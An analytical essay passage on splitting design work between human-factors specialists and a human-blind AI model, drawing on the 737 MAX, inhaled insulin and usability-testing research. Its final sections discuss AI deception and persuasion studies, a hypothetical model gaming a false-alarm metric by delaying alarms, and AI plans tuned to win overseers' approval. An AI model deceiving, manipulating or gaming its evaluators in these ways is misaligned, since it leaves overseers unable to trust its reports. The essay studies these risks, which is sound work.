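In the warehouse, a wrong assumption about people slowed work by a few seconds per package. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned casings, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

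On 29 October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same kind of sensor fault.

Two official reviews from 2019 examined how the design had passed its safety checks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, wrote *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*. Both reviews relied on preliminary information about the accidents.

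#### Four seconds

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction, according to JATR. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome.

The four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react, came from FAA guidance for test flights. JATR found no studies that supported them. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, but an airline pilot on an ordinary flight doesn't expect a fault. The three-second figure also dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. JATR cited FAA studies in which pilots of small aircraft took many seconds, and occasionally many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance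 suggests, even when they expected the event.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the simulated stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them and the nose going down, and could feel the control column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement regardless of its cause.

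On a real aircraft, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. It also caused alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to decide which of several simultaneous problems to deal with, while the test pilots had one fairly clear problem. In the notation used earlier, Boeing had measured r(x) under conditions that a sensor failure would not produce.

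The flight recorders show how far the crews' responses differed from the assumptions:

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot responds correctly within four seconds | The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, and only partly corrected the movement |
| The crew returns the aircraft to balance after each activation | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 activations in six minutes, but not the last few completely |
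| The crew follows the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither accident crew did so during the first activation; the Ethiopian crew later cut power to the stabiliser motor, then apparently restored it |

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. The captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it again. He then completed the flight using manual trim. The NTSB pointed out that the responses differed on all three flights, so even a more accurate average than four seconds would have described pilots' behaviour poorly.

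#### How the assumption shaped the design

Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A hazard's classification determines how much protection engineers have to build in. JATR found that MCAS lacked features such as a comparison between sensors or limits on its authority that would have contained the effects of a failure.

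The technical design and the pilots' response depended on each other. The pilots' expected response justified a system that could act on one faulty sensor. When that sensor failed, it set off several alerts and repeated nose-down movements, which made the expected response less likely.

Boeing also changed the design but kept the same assumption. It first intended MCAS for high speeds and extended it to low speeds during flight testing. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the change in a simulator in 2016 and left the hazard classification as it was. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later software versions, including the one in the certified aircraft. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the balance each time.

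At least one warning came from inside Boeing. The House Transportation Committee's report on the 737 MAX describes a simulator test in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

#### Where the human-factors review was

JATR found that nobody had marked MCAS as needing extra human-factors scrutiny, so nobody designed human-factors tests for it. Boeing did not identify it as having to comply with the rule on equipment used by flight crews. The description of MCAS had also been removed from the draft of the crew's operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system.

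Part of the problem was that regulators reviewing a new version of an old aircraft examine only what has changed and whatever the changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they seemed to fall outside the review. But a sensor fault that had once caused confusing alerts could now also make MCAS move the stabiliser. JATR concluded that MCAS had invalidated the old assumptions about how crews would respond to such a fault, and that Boeing had reused those assumptions without formally retesting them. It recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

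The FAA was badly placed to notice because it had very few human-factors specialists working on aircraft certification. The Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents and went to groups that had little contact with each other. In testimony to Congress, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley criticised both the pilots' interface and the process used to design it.

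Boeing's engineers could reason about people, and the company had plenty of pilots to ask. The NTSB also noted that training, operations and earlier experience affect how pilots respond, so the design was not the only influence on what the crews did. Still, the case suggests that even people who know a lot about human behaviour can treat a response as fixed and stop thinking about it. A human-blind model would have no basis for questioning the four-second figure, so the specialists would have to do it alone.

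### Inhaled insulin

Exubera, Pfizer's inhaled insulin, worked, but people didn't want it. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved it in January 2006. It replaced the fast-acting insulin that people with diabetes inject before meals, and in trials it controlled blood sugar about as well as injections. Sales were only $12 million in the first nine months of 2007. Pfizer withdrew the product that October and took a $2.8 billion charge.

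The inhaler is the best-known explanation. A patient inserted a packet of powder, pumped a handle to compress air, released the powder into a clear chamber and breathed in the cloud. With the chamber open, the device was about the size of a can of tennis balls. People need mealtime insulin in restaurants and at work, so a device that is awkward to carry or embarrassing to use can lead to missed doses. The chamber was there so that the patient could inhale the dispersed powder slowly. An engineer judging the inhaler by how reliably it delivered the dose could have been quite satisfied with it.

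There are several other explanations. The lungs absorbed insulin inefficiently, so each dose needed roughly ten times as much as an injection. This helped make the treatment expensive, and insurers were reluctant to pay. In Britain, the body that advises the health service on value for money restricted Exubera to patients with severe problems with injections. Patients needed lung-function tests before starting and regularly afterwards, and smokers could not use it. Many still had to inject long-acting insulin, so they used both the new device and a needle. Injection pens with very fine needles had also made injecting much less unpleasant.

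Dosing was also confusing. Patients and doctors were used to counting insulin in units, but the packets were labelled as 1 or 3 milligrams, and 1 milligram corresponded to about 3 units. Three small packets delivered noticeably more insulin than one large one, although the labelled amounts were equal, so a patient who ran out of large packets and used three small ones instead could easily take too much.

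Pfizer reported in 2008 that six patients had developed lung cancer with Exubera, against one with the comparison treatments. All six Exubera patients had smoked in the past. The report can't explain the poor sales because it came after the withdrawal, though general worries about the lungs may have put doctors off earlier.

Afrezza, a later inhaled insulin, provides a rough test of these explanations. The FDA approved it in 2014, and its inhaler was about the size of a whistle. It also sold poorly at first, and in 2016 the drug company Sanofi gave up its agreement to market it. Afrezza patients needed lung tests too, and cost was again an obstacle. This suggests that a smaller inhaler alone would not have saved Exubera, though it doesn't show that the size was harmless. Nobody ran an experiment that changed one feature at a time, and the problems probably made each other worse. For example,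 a patient might accept a large inhaler if it replaced every injection, or accept one daily injection if the inhaler fitted in a pocket.

### What a better brief could have prevented

A better brief could have prevented the worst part of the 737 MAX design. The FAA's review lists three safety issues with MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and its authority over the stabiliser. Engineers can correct all three without knowing anything about pilots. The brief could have required that no single sensor fault move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column, however long the pilot takes to act. An AI that does not model people could design to that requirement.

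Such a requirement removes the need for a reaction time, which is safer than trying to estimate one. In the formula for dF/dx, it makes ∂F/∂h small, so r′(x) no longer matters much. According to JATR, Boeing's own instructions for safe design also called for eliminating a hazard or adding protective features before relying on the pilot. The specialists may therefore contribute most to a brief by identifying where a design relies on people and asking the model to find a design that doesn't.

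Some of the problem would have remained, because pilots still need to know what is wrong when a sensor fails, and the meaning of each alert depends on which others are active. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop design standards for tools that help pilots see which action comes first. Specialists can't specify the right combination of alerts in advance, because they would have to predict how crews interpret combinations that don't exist yet. Engineers and specialists have to design the alerts together and test them with crews who don't know which fault is coming.

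For the warehouse, a brief would have been enough if it had included a function predicting the workers' behaviour. Someone would also have to keep updating the function, since workers may respond differently once the algorithm starts giving them larger boxes. An ordinary brief with a fixed allowance for deviations would have missed most of the benefit, because the deviations were concentrated in certain orders.

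The design work for Exubera is harder to divide. A maximum size for the inhaler, a maximum price per dose and a rule that equal labelled doses must deliver equal amounts of insulin are technical requirements that a human-blind model could use. The model might well have shown that no design met all three, which would have been very useful for Pfizer to know before it built the product. But how much inconvenience patients would tolerate to avoid some of their injections depended on the whole package, including the tests and the injections they would still need. To find out, Pfizer would have had to offer people different packages and watch what they did over several months. It might have learned that no inhaled insulin available at the time would sell.

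The respirator also needs joint work if nobody knows how long people will wear each mask. The manufacturer can lend prototypes to workers, record how long they wear them, and then ask the model to fix whatever makes people take the masks off.

### Recognising coupling early

The formula for dF/dx suggests two checks, and a human-blind model can do most of the first. The specialists name the human quantity as a variable without explaining it, and the model calculates how much that variable would have to differ between two designs to reverse the choice between them. For the respirators, a difference of about two percentage points in wearing time is enough. An experienced safety officer would immediately say that workers' wearing time could easily differ by that much. If the required difference had been 40 points, the manufacturer could have ignored the coupling and chosen the higher protection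 factor.

The ranking changes only when the two masks have different wearing times. The hose mask ranks first whether workers wear both masks 90% or 99% of the time, so testing one high and one low value for both masks makes the result look robust. A developer who asked the model for an ordinary sensitivity analysis could easily miss the change in ranking.

The second check is whether the response really changes with the design. Early on, specialists can give people rough mock-ups of two very different designs, rather than only imagining them, and see whether people behave differently. This needs fewer people and less polish than a final test because the specialists are looking for a large difference. As Simon's delay implies, they should also run at least one of these trials long enough for habits to form.

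Some warning signs take less work to find because they are in documents the project already has. If a safety analysis lists a person's action as the main protection against a hazard, ∂F/∂h is large by definition, as it was with MCAS. JATR recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard whose key protection is crew action, to see whether it might be catastrophic. Another sign is a figure for human response taken from an earlier product, especially if the new design changes what people see or hear when something fails. Records of people ignoring instructions on the current product, for example by silencing alarms or swapping boxes, are also a sign, because they show that people already respond differently from the way the specification assumes.

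After a late change to the technical design, the specialists should also recheck every number about people in the brief. Extending MCAS to low speeds looked like adding to a table of values in the software. JATR observed that an aircraft alone may be merely complicated, with effects roughly proportional to their causes, but that an aircraft with its crew is complex, so small changes can have very large effects.

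All of these checks depend on someone naming the right variable. A model asked how long a pilot could wait before MCAS became dangerous would have produced a useful answer, and a ten-second delay would have looked much worse than a four-second one. But the answer would have left out the stick shaker and the conflicting airspeeds unless the brief included everything else the sensor controlled. Specialists can reduce the risk of such omissions by asking the model to list every signal that reaches a person when a given part fails, which is a purely technical question. They can then present all those signals together in the simulator.

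## How well specialists judge designs, and how the alternatives compare

However good the brief is, specialists still have to do the last step, which is to look at a candidate design and notice what is wrong with it. The human-blind model can't do this for them. Researchers have measured how well usability specialists do it, mostly on software, and the results are somewhat worrying.

### The evaluator effect

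Two usability specialists who examine the same product usually find different problems, which is known as the *evaluator effect*. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of three common methods. In a heuristic evaluation, a specialist checks an interface against general design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, she follows a strict procedure to work out whether users could find their way through a task. In a thinking-aloud study, she watches users who describe their thoughts as they work. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, and they did so about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

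The usual measure of agreement is the number of problems that both evaluators found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues give an example in which one evaluator found 14 problems, another found 17, and 10 were on both lists. The two lists contain 21 different problems, so agreement is 10/21, or 48%. This figure sounds low even though each evaluator found more than half of the problems the other found.

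Other ways of counting also show large differences between evaluators. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by just one.

In a larger replication, *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recordings of five users. Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one person rated serious or critical, the figure was 50% with a moderator and 40% without. The professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several people reported, between 24% and 30% were critical according to one professional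 and minor according to another. On a pump project, one reviewer might therefore reject a design because of a fault that another would leave for the next version.

Agreement depends heavily on how much the evaluators have in common. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 results, with a median agreement of 27%. The lowest, 4%, came from a study in which four teams each evaluated a desktop calendar in their own way. Only one of the 162 problems they listed was on all four lists. When evaluators watched the same participants, the median was 59%. Sauro and colleagues later added the 2014 results and gave an average of 48% for studies of this kind. This average appears to be a mean rather than a median, so the real drop is probably smaller. In Sauro and colleagues' own test, four evaluators who watched 16 people look for a flight on an airline's website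 agreed 41% of the time.

Some of this disagreement arises because evaluators have different ideas of what counts as a usability problem. The four evaluators made 119 entries, which the researchers reduced to 38 problems by merging duplicates and removing suggestions and harmless observations. If they had kept the suggestions, agreement would have fallen to about 36%. One evaluator also reported a label that no participant had mentioned.

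Hertzum and Jacobsen recommended adding reviewers as a remedy. If each specialist independently had a one-in-three chance of finding any given problem, three specialists would find about 70% of the problems, and five would find 87%. The gain is probably smaller for subtle problems, which everyone is likely to miss. Extra reviewers also add to the cost of every round.

### How medical device rules check usability

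Regulators don't rely on specialists' opinions alone. The main American document is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), a set of non-binding recommendations that the agency revised in August 2026. The revision brought its terms closer to international standards, including IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020), which covers usability engineering for medical devices. The agency's core expectations did not change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

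Both documents describe a process, not a score a device has to reach. The manufacturer identifies the *critical tasks*, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and improves the design through analysis and small trials. It then runs a *validation test* of the final design with people who represent real users, which normally rules out its own employees. In the 2016 edition, the FDA recommends giving participants about as much training as real users would get, then waiting at least an hour or so, and sometimes days, before the test to allow for forgetting.

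During the test, observers record mistakes and "close calls", in which a participant goes wrong but recovers in time. They interview the participants afterwards, since some people make several mistakes without noticing any, and others make none but describe a screen that nearly misled them. In one hypothetical example from the FDA, three people start to purge an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. The observers learn from the interviews that the options on the screen confused them. Two others who performed the task correctly mention the same confusion. The manufacturer changes the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake.

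This procedure removes some causes of the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen blamed the effect on vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem, whereas the FDA wants manufacturers to define successful performance of each task before the test. Evaluators are also less likely to overlook someone purging a line into a patient than a confusing label on an airline's website. But specialists still have to decide which tasks are critical. The FDA warns that infrequent but hazardous situations can be difficult to identify, and a test is unlikely to reveal a danger in a task it leaves out.

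Manufacturers don't always have to repeat the test when they modify a device. In May 2026, FDA (2026) announced separate guidance on the human-factors information that manufacturers should submit. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that if a modification affects critical tasks but the existing protections still work, the manufacturer can consider submitting a written rationale with objective evidence instead of a new test. This is sensible for a small change, but Boeing's engineers also believed that their earlier assumptions about pilots still held. If an AI has changed dozens of details at once, specialists would have a hard time showing that the old protections still work.

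### Fifteen participants

The 2016 edition recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses would be one group and patients who use the pump at home another, so the manufacturer would need at least 30 people. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues report in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* that the agency has suggested a minimum of 25 for some products, such as infusion pumps.

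If a problem affects a share p of users, and participants are a random sample, the chance of seeing it at least once among N participants is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A test with 15 participants has about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95^15) of revealing a problem that affects 5% of users.

| Share of users affected | Chance with 15 participants | Chance with 25 participants | Participants needed for a 90% chance |
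| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14% | 22% | 230 |
| 5% | 54% | 72% | 45 |
| 10% | 79% | 93% | 22 |
| 20% | 96% | Over 99% | 11 |

A fault in the top row can still do a lot of harm. If nurses make a particular mistake once in every hundred times they program a pump, a hospital that programs its pumps a thousand times a week can expect ten such mistakes a week.

The FDA supports its figure with a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people with different levels of experience used the same software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the problems on average, and never less than 90%. These percentages are compatible with the 54% above because they refer only to problems that turned up among the 60 participants. A problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60, and so of not being counted. Borsci and colleagues also point out that other researchers can't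 check the experiment because the data are not available.

Averages can make a small sample look better than it is. Suppose that half the problems in a pump each affect 39% of users and the other half each affect 1%. Fifteen people would find nearly all of the common problems but only 14% of the rare ones, or about 57% overall. Using the average rate of 20%, the formula predicts that they would find 96%.

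Borsci and colleagues conclude that no fixed number of participants can guarantee a reliable test. They propose that manufacturers estimate the share of problems found so far after each participant, and stop when that share reaches a chosen threshold. They suggest 97% for medical devices and 100% for some safety-critical tasks. Another approach compares the cost of more participants with the harm from errors the test would otherwise miss. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* describes the use of this approach on a needle-free adrenaline injector. After the first 20 participants, the initial estimate of the best sample size was 100.

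The agency acknowledges that the right number of participants is hard to calculate in advance. It sees the test mainly as a way to find the causes of mistakes rather than to measure how often they happen, so one participant's mistake can be enough to justify a redesign. A small sample is therefore more useful here than for estimating an error rate, but a problem still has to occur at least once, and an observer has to notice it.

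### Judging a design that nobody has seen before

For an ordinary pump, the test with 15 people is only part of the evidence. In the 2016 edition, the FDA also expects the manufacturer to summarise the known problems with earlier models and similar devices, and there are tens of thousands of reports about infusion pumps. If a human-blind model designs a pump with an unfamiliar way of setting the dose, much of this record no longer applies. The specialists then have less evidence for choosing the critical tasks, and they have to rely on the test to find problems they would otherwise have known about from experience.

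Early rounds of review tend to remove the common problems and leave rare ones that small tests usually miss. If the interface stayed the same for six rounds of testing with 15 new participants each, 90 people would try it, and the chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of users would be 99%. But if the model redesigns the interface every round, only 15 people try each version, and the chance of seeing such a problem in the final version is 54%. Specialists should therefore freeze the parts of the interface that have done well and let the model change only the rest.

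They could also ask for a conventional interface with an unconventional mechanism behind it. Nurses would then use familiar controls, and the old reports would remain relevant. This keeps most of the new design's advantage if the advantage comes from a better motor or battery, but less of it if the advantage comes from a new way of working.

A project can test how well its specialists find faults. An engineer could plant 20 realistic faults in a set of mock-ups, such as a missing unit or two alarms that sound alike, without telling the specialists where they are. If the specialists find 14, they probably catch about 70% of faults of that kind. The exercise would not measure how well they find faults that nobody thought to plant.

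### What studies of people working with AI have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, comparing each human-AI combination with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. On average, the combinations did worse by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (effect size −0.23). The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were more promising in tasks that required people to create something. Combinations tended to gain when the human alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

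Most of these experiments don't resemble the division of labour between specialists and a human-blind model, in which each has a different job. Typically, an AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so both worked on the same question and the person had to judge when the advice was good. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive but not statistically significant, and three experiments are too few to draw a conclusion.

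A more recent field experiment supports the case for an unrestricted model. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but people who used AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. A human-blind model could not help in this way, because balancing the two sides requires some knowledge of both. However, the participants were developing ideas and did not have to find out whether customers could use the resulting products safely.

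### Three alternatives

The main alternatives keep some of the same jobs but give them to someone else:

| Arrangement | Who writes the requirements | Who does the engineering | Who judges the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Division of labour | Specialists | Human-blind model | Specialists, with user tests |
| Unrestricted model throughout | Unrestricted model | Unrestricted model | Unrestricted model, with simulated users |
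| Drexler's translator | Users, through an AI translator | Narrow AI solvers | Users, through the translator |
| Specialists as reviewers | Unrestricted model | Human-blind model or narrow solvers | Specialists, with user tests |

#### An unrestricted model that does both parts

An unrestricted model could make specialists unnecessary if it judged usability as well as they do. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared evaluations of two apps by five experienced practitioners and a language model that can process images. The model found 73% and 77% of the usability problems, compared with 57% and 63% for the practitioners. It was especially good at finding layout problems but had trouble with some design conventions and with problems that involved more than one screen.

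AI appears to do much worse in another comparison from the same year. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o identified only 21% of the problems that human experts had found. It also reported 27 new problems and raised several false alarms. Human experts also miss much of what other experts find, so the low overlap is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems. Both comparisons used models that newer ones have surpassed, so they are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for than to how well the best models do now.

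Developers can also use language models to simulate the people in a usability test. *UXAgent* (2025), by Lu, Yao and colleagues, describes a system that generates simulated users and has them try a website. Five usability researchers reviewed the system and liked the idea but had concerns about its use in future studies. Readers can't tell from these opinions whether the simulated users make the same mistakes as real ones.

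The main attraction of testing a pump on simulated users is scale. A developer could run 230 simulated nurses overnight, enough for a 90% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of them. But that figure holds only if the simulated nurses vary in the same ways as real nurses. If the model leaves out the fact that wet gloves make a touchscreen unreliable, none of the 230 runs will show the problem. And if the same model designed the pump, the design probably has the same omission. Simulated users are therefore most useful for removing obvious faults before the specialists spend time on a design.

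#### Drexler's translator

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed putting an AI system between users and engineering systems that contain very little information about people. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for "minimum description length"), Drexler (2015) assumed that AI could already improve itself rapidly and that developers couldn't tell what was inside the resulting systems. He suggested using such an AI to produce the most compact system that could still learn. A compact system has no room for facts it can easily learn later, such as vocabulary. Developers would then teach copies of it separate subjects and control what each copy learned.

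In the engineering version, a "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the requirements with the user in words and diagrams. A second component turns the result into an essentially physical description of the task. Other systems generate designs, test them in simulation and score them. An explanation component translates physical descriptions back into a form the bot can present, and could report requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet. The bot and the translating components take no part in the engineering.

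This would make rounds much faster than having specialists write every brief by hand. Drexler also included a catalogue where the system stores successful designs in physical terms, so the solvers can build on earlier work even if the developers restart them from the same state for each task. A human-blind model could use a similar catalogue, which would avoid the danger of training it on old briefs and reviews.

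The translator is a weaker substitute for the specialists than it first appears. Drexler gave it knowledge of one engineering field and of the user's language and preferences. With that, it can understand a hospital manager who asks for a quieter pump, but it can't warn her that nurses will miss a quieter alarm. A translator that could do the ergonomist's job would need extensive knowledge of how people behave. That knowledge, combined with its control over how users see every design, would make it the system most able to mislead them. Drexler recognised that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and he did not claim that his techniques could ensure safety by themselves.

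#### Specialists as reviewers

In the last arrangement, an unrestricted model drafts the brief and predicts how people will respond to each candidate design, and the specialists check its work. The evaluator effect is an argument for this arrangement, because a model that finds different problems from the specialists is useful even if it is no better than they are. An ergonomist who tends to overlook layout problems could gain a lot from a model that finds them, and she could correct its mistakes about what happens across several screens.

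However, the specialists would be reviewing AI advice, which is close to the situation where Vaccaro and colleagues found losses. A reviewer who starts from the model's list may check only the items on it. Specialists could reduce this risk by writing their own lists first and then combining them with the model's. They would still have to decide which of the model's extra problems are real, which would take some of the time saved on the brief.

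This arrangement seems likely to produce better designs than the original division of labour, because it keeps real users and independent specialists and adds a fast source of knowledge about people. However, it brings back an AI with detailed knowledge of people, even if that AI does none of the engineering. A developer who considers such an AI too dangerous to use at all could not adopt this arrangement.

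### The competitiveness objection

Critics argue that human-blind models give up too much performance. Christiano made this objection to the behaviorist genie, and counting the facts a design requires makes it more precise. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can, at best, halve the number of acceptable designs. Choosing one of the 59,049 possible school timetables in the experiment by Drossman and colleagues takes about 16 such facts, and designing a hospital takes far more. An AI must understand people very well to supply all of these facts itself and interpret them correctly. If it can't, people have to supply them, and the design will be worse wherever they run out of time or forget something.

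Specialists weaken the objection but can't remove it, because they write far more slowly than an unrestricted model can guess. General safety rules don't help much either. A rule such as "avoid drastic changes" eliminates many bad plans but gives a designer little information about what people want.

A company that uses a human-blind model will also lose customers to a rival with a more useful system, unless it has a large lead or all developers accept the same restriction. The disadvantage should be smaller for medical devices, because every manufacturer is expected to test its products on real users. An unrestricted model could eliminate much of the briefing, but its owner would still have to recruit nurses for those tests.

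Hubinger wrote in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that one of the most valuable uses of a first advanced AI might be to help align the second, that is, to make it pursue what people want. He argued that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that can't do this, because its safety depends on not thinking about people at all. It could even make matters worse if its technology made advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. Hubinger suggested directing it towards applications that might help, such as simulating a whole human brain, but was unsure whether this was possible or useful.

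His claim is probably a little too strong. Some alignment work is mathematics or software engineering, such as proving that a program meets its specification, and a human-blind model could help with that. But specialists can't convert the central question, what people want from an AI, into a problem that doesn't mention people. Alignment research as a whole is therefore about as poorly suited to the division of labour as any subject could be.

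The main reply to the competitiveness objection is that many valuable problems need little knowledge of people. Hubinger mentioned protein folding and nanotechnology, and argued that the economic benefits could exceed those of any other form of advanced AI. Drexler's examples include theorem proving, computer architecture, and the combined structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of a hypersonic aircraft. Researchers looking for a stronger alloy or a better battery material can also state the goal in physical units and check the answer in a laboratory, as they can check AlphaFold's predictions.

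This reply is convincing for research problems, although the results of Hassid and colleagues suggest that a model trained without ordinary text may be somewhat worse even at problems that don't involve people. The reply also covers only part of the work of turning a discovery into a product. A model can search for a battery material without information about users, but once the battery goes into a pump that a patient wears under her clothes, someone has to decide how warm it may get.

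## Whether the safety benefit survives the handover

A limit on how warm a wearable pump's battery may get is also a fact about human skin. Over a long project, specialists give the model hundreds of such requirements, along with their verdicts on its candidate designs. Developers chose a human-blind model to keep this kind of information away from it, so the safety case for dividing the work depends on three premises:

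1. A system without a human model is worse at deceiving people.
2. When such a system returns a design that looks good, this is better evidence that the design really is good.
3. Specialists can pass on human requirements without giving back the knowledge that the developers withheld.

Kumar and Garrabrant argued for the first two in *Thoughts on Human Models*. The third is specific to the division of labour, although they warned that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people reveal a little about them.

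### Deceiving people without reasoning about their minds

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that deliberately deceiving someone requires understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. It describes research in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies but an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. Researchers don't know whether size, memorised text or later training made the difference.

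This argument covers only deliberate deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of language models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour looked deceptive even though the deceptive mechanism proposed for it was absent. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer. A model with no information about recipients could not adjust its answers to what they know, but it could still mislead people by accident. For example, if the brief asks for few false alarms in a 24-hour simulation, the model might delay every alarm until the simulation is over. The reviewers would see an excellent score and conclude that the pump was reliable.

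Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether persuasion requires reasoning about minds at all. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In others, it had to ask or guess. The target was either a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing an assigned role, or a person with their own views. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, and human persuaders succeeded:

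| Target | o3, target's views visible | o3, views hidden | People, views visible | People, views hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person in an assigned role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with their own views | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

When the target was the program and o3 had to find out its views, o3 did no better than chance. With people, o3 was at least as persuasive as human persuaders were, although its lead was not statistically significant when the views were hidden. It asked role-players with hidden views what they knew or valued less than once every two games, but gave them more than twice as many facts as the human persuaders did.

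These results weaken the first premise, but less than they appear to. The role-players almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same facts, so o3 was not tricking them into bad decisions. The researchers also had to exclude more than half of the games with human targets, which left only 18 and 23 games for o3 in the last row. Most importantly, o3 had learned from human text, which is full of arguments that people wrote to persuade each other. The experiment suggests that developers would have to remove persuasive writing from the training data as well as psychology, but it provides little evidence about a model trained on neither.

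Garrabrant later put more weight on a different argument, about how easily developers could detect manipulation. In his published conversation with Shah, he said that after perhaps 20 years of serious work, developers might be able to tell whether an advanced system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. If the system is not supposed to model people at all, developers only have to look for any sign that it does. Shah was more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it gets harder when the permitted behaviour is close to manipulation.

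Specialists make this inspection harder. If the brief includes a function that predicts how nurses respond to alarms, as coupled designs often require, then some of the model's calculations about what people will do are legitimate. Inspectors would need to list the functions the specialists supplied and look for any calculations about people that went beyond them, which may be manageable with three functions but probably not with two hundred.

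### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrated the second premise with the mass transit system. Developers have built a powerful AI system and are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger cities to see how it performs under unfamiliar conditions. The system returns plans that look reasonable, with supporting arguments and figures. The developers must then decide whether to use it for the real city.

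If the system has no human model, it cannot have aimed for the developers' approval, so a plan that looks good to them is probably good. If it does have a human model, its plans will suit the developers' judgement as well as the needs of passengers, and a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to an exam. The more a student studies past papers instead of the subject, the more the mark reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

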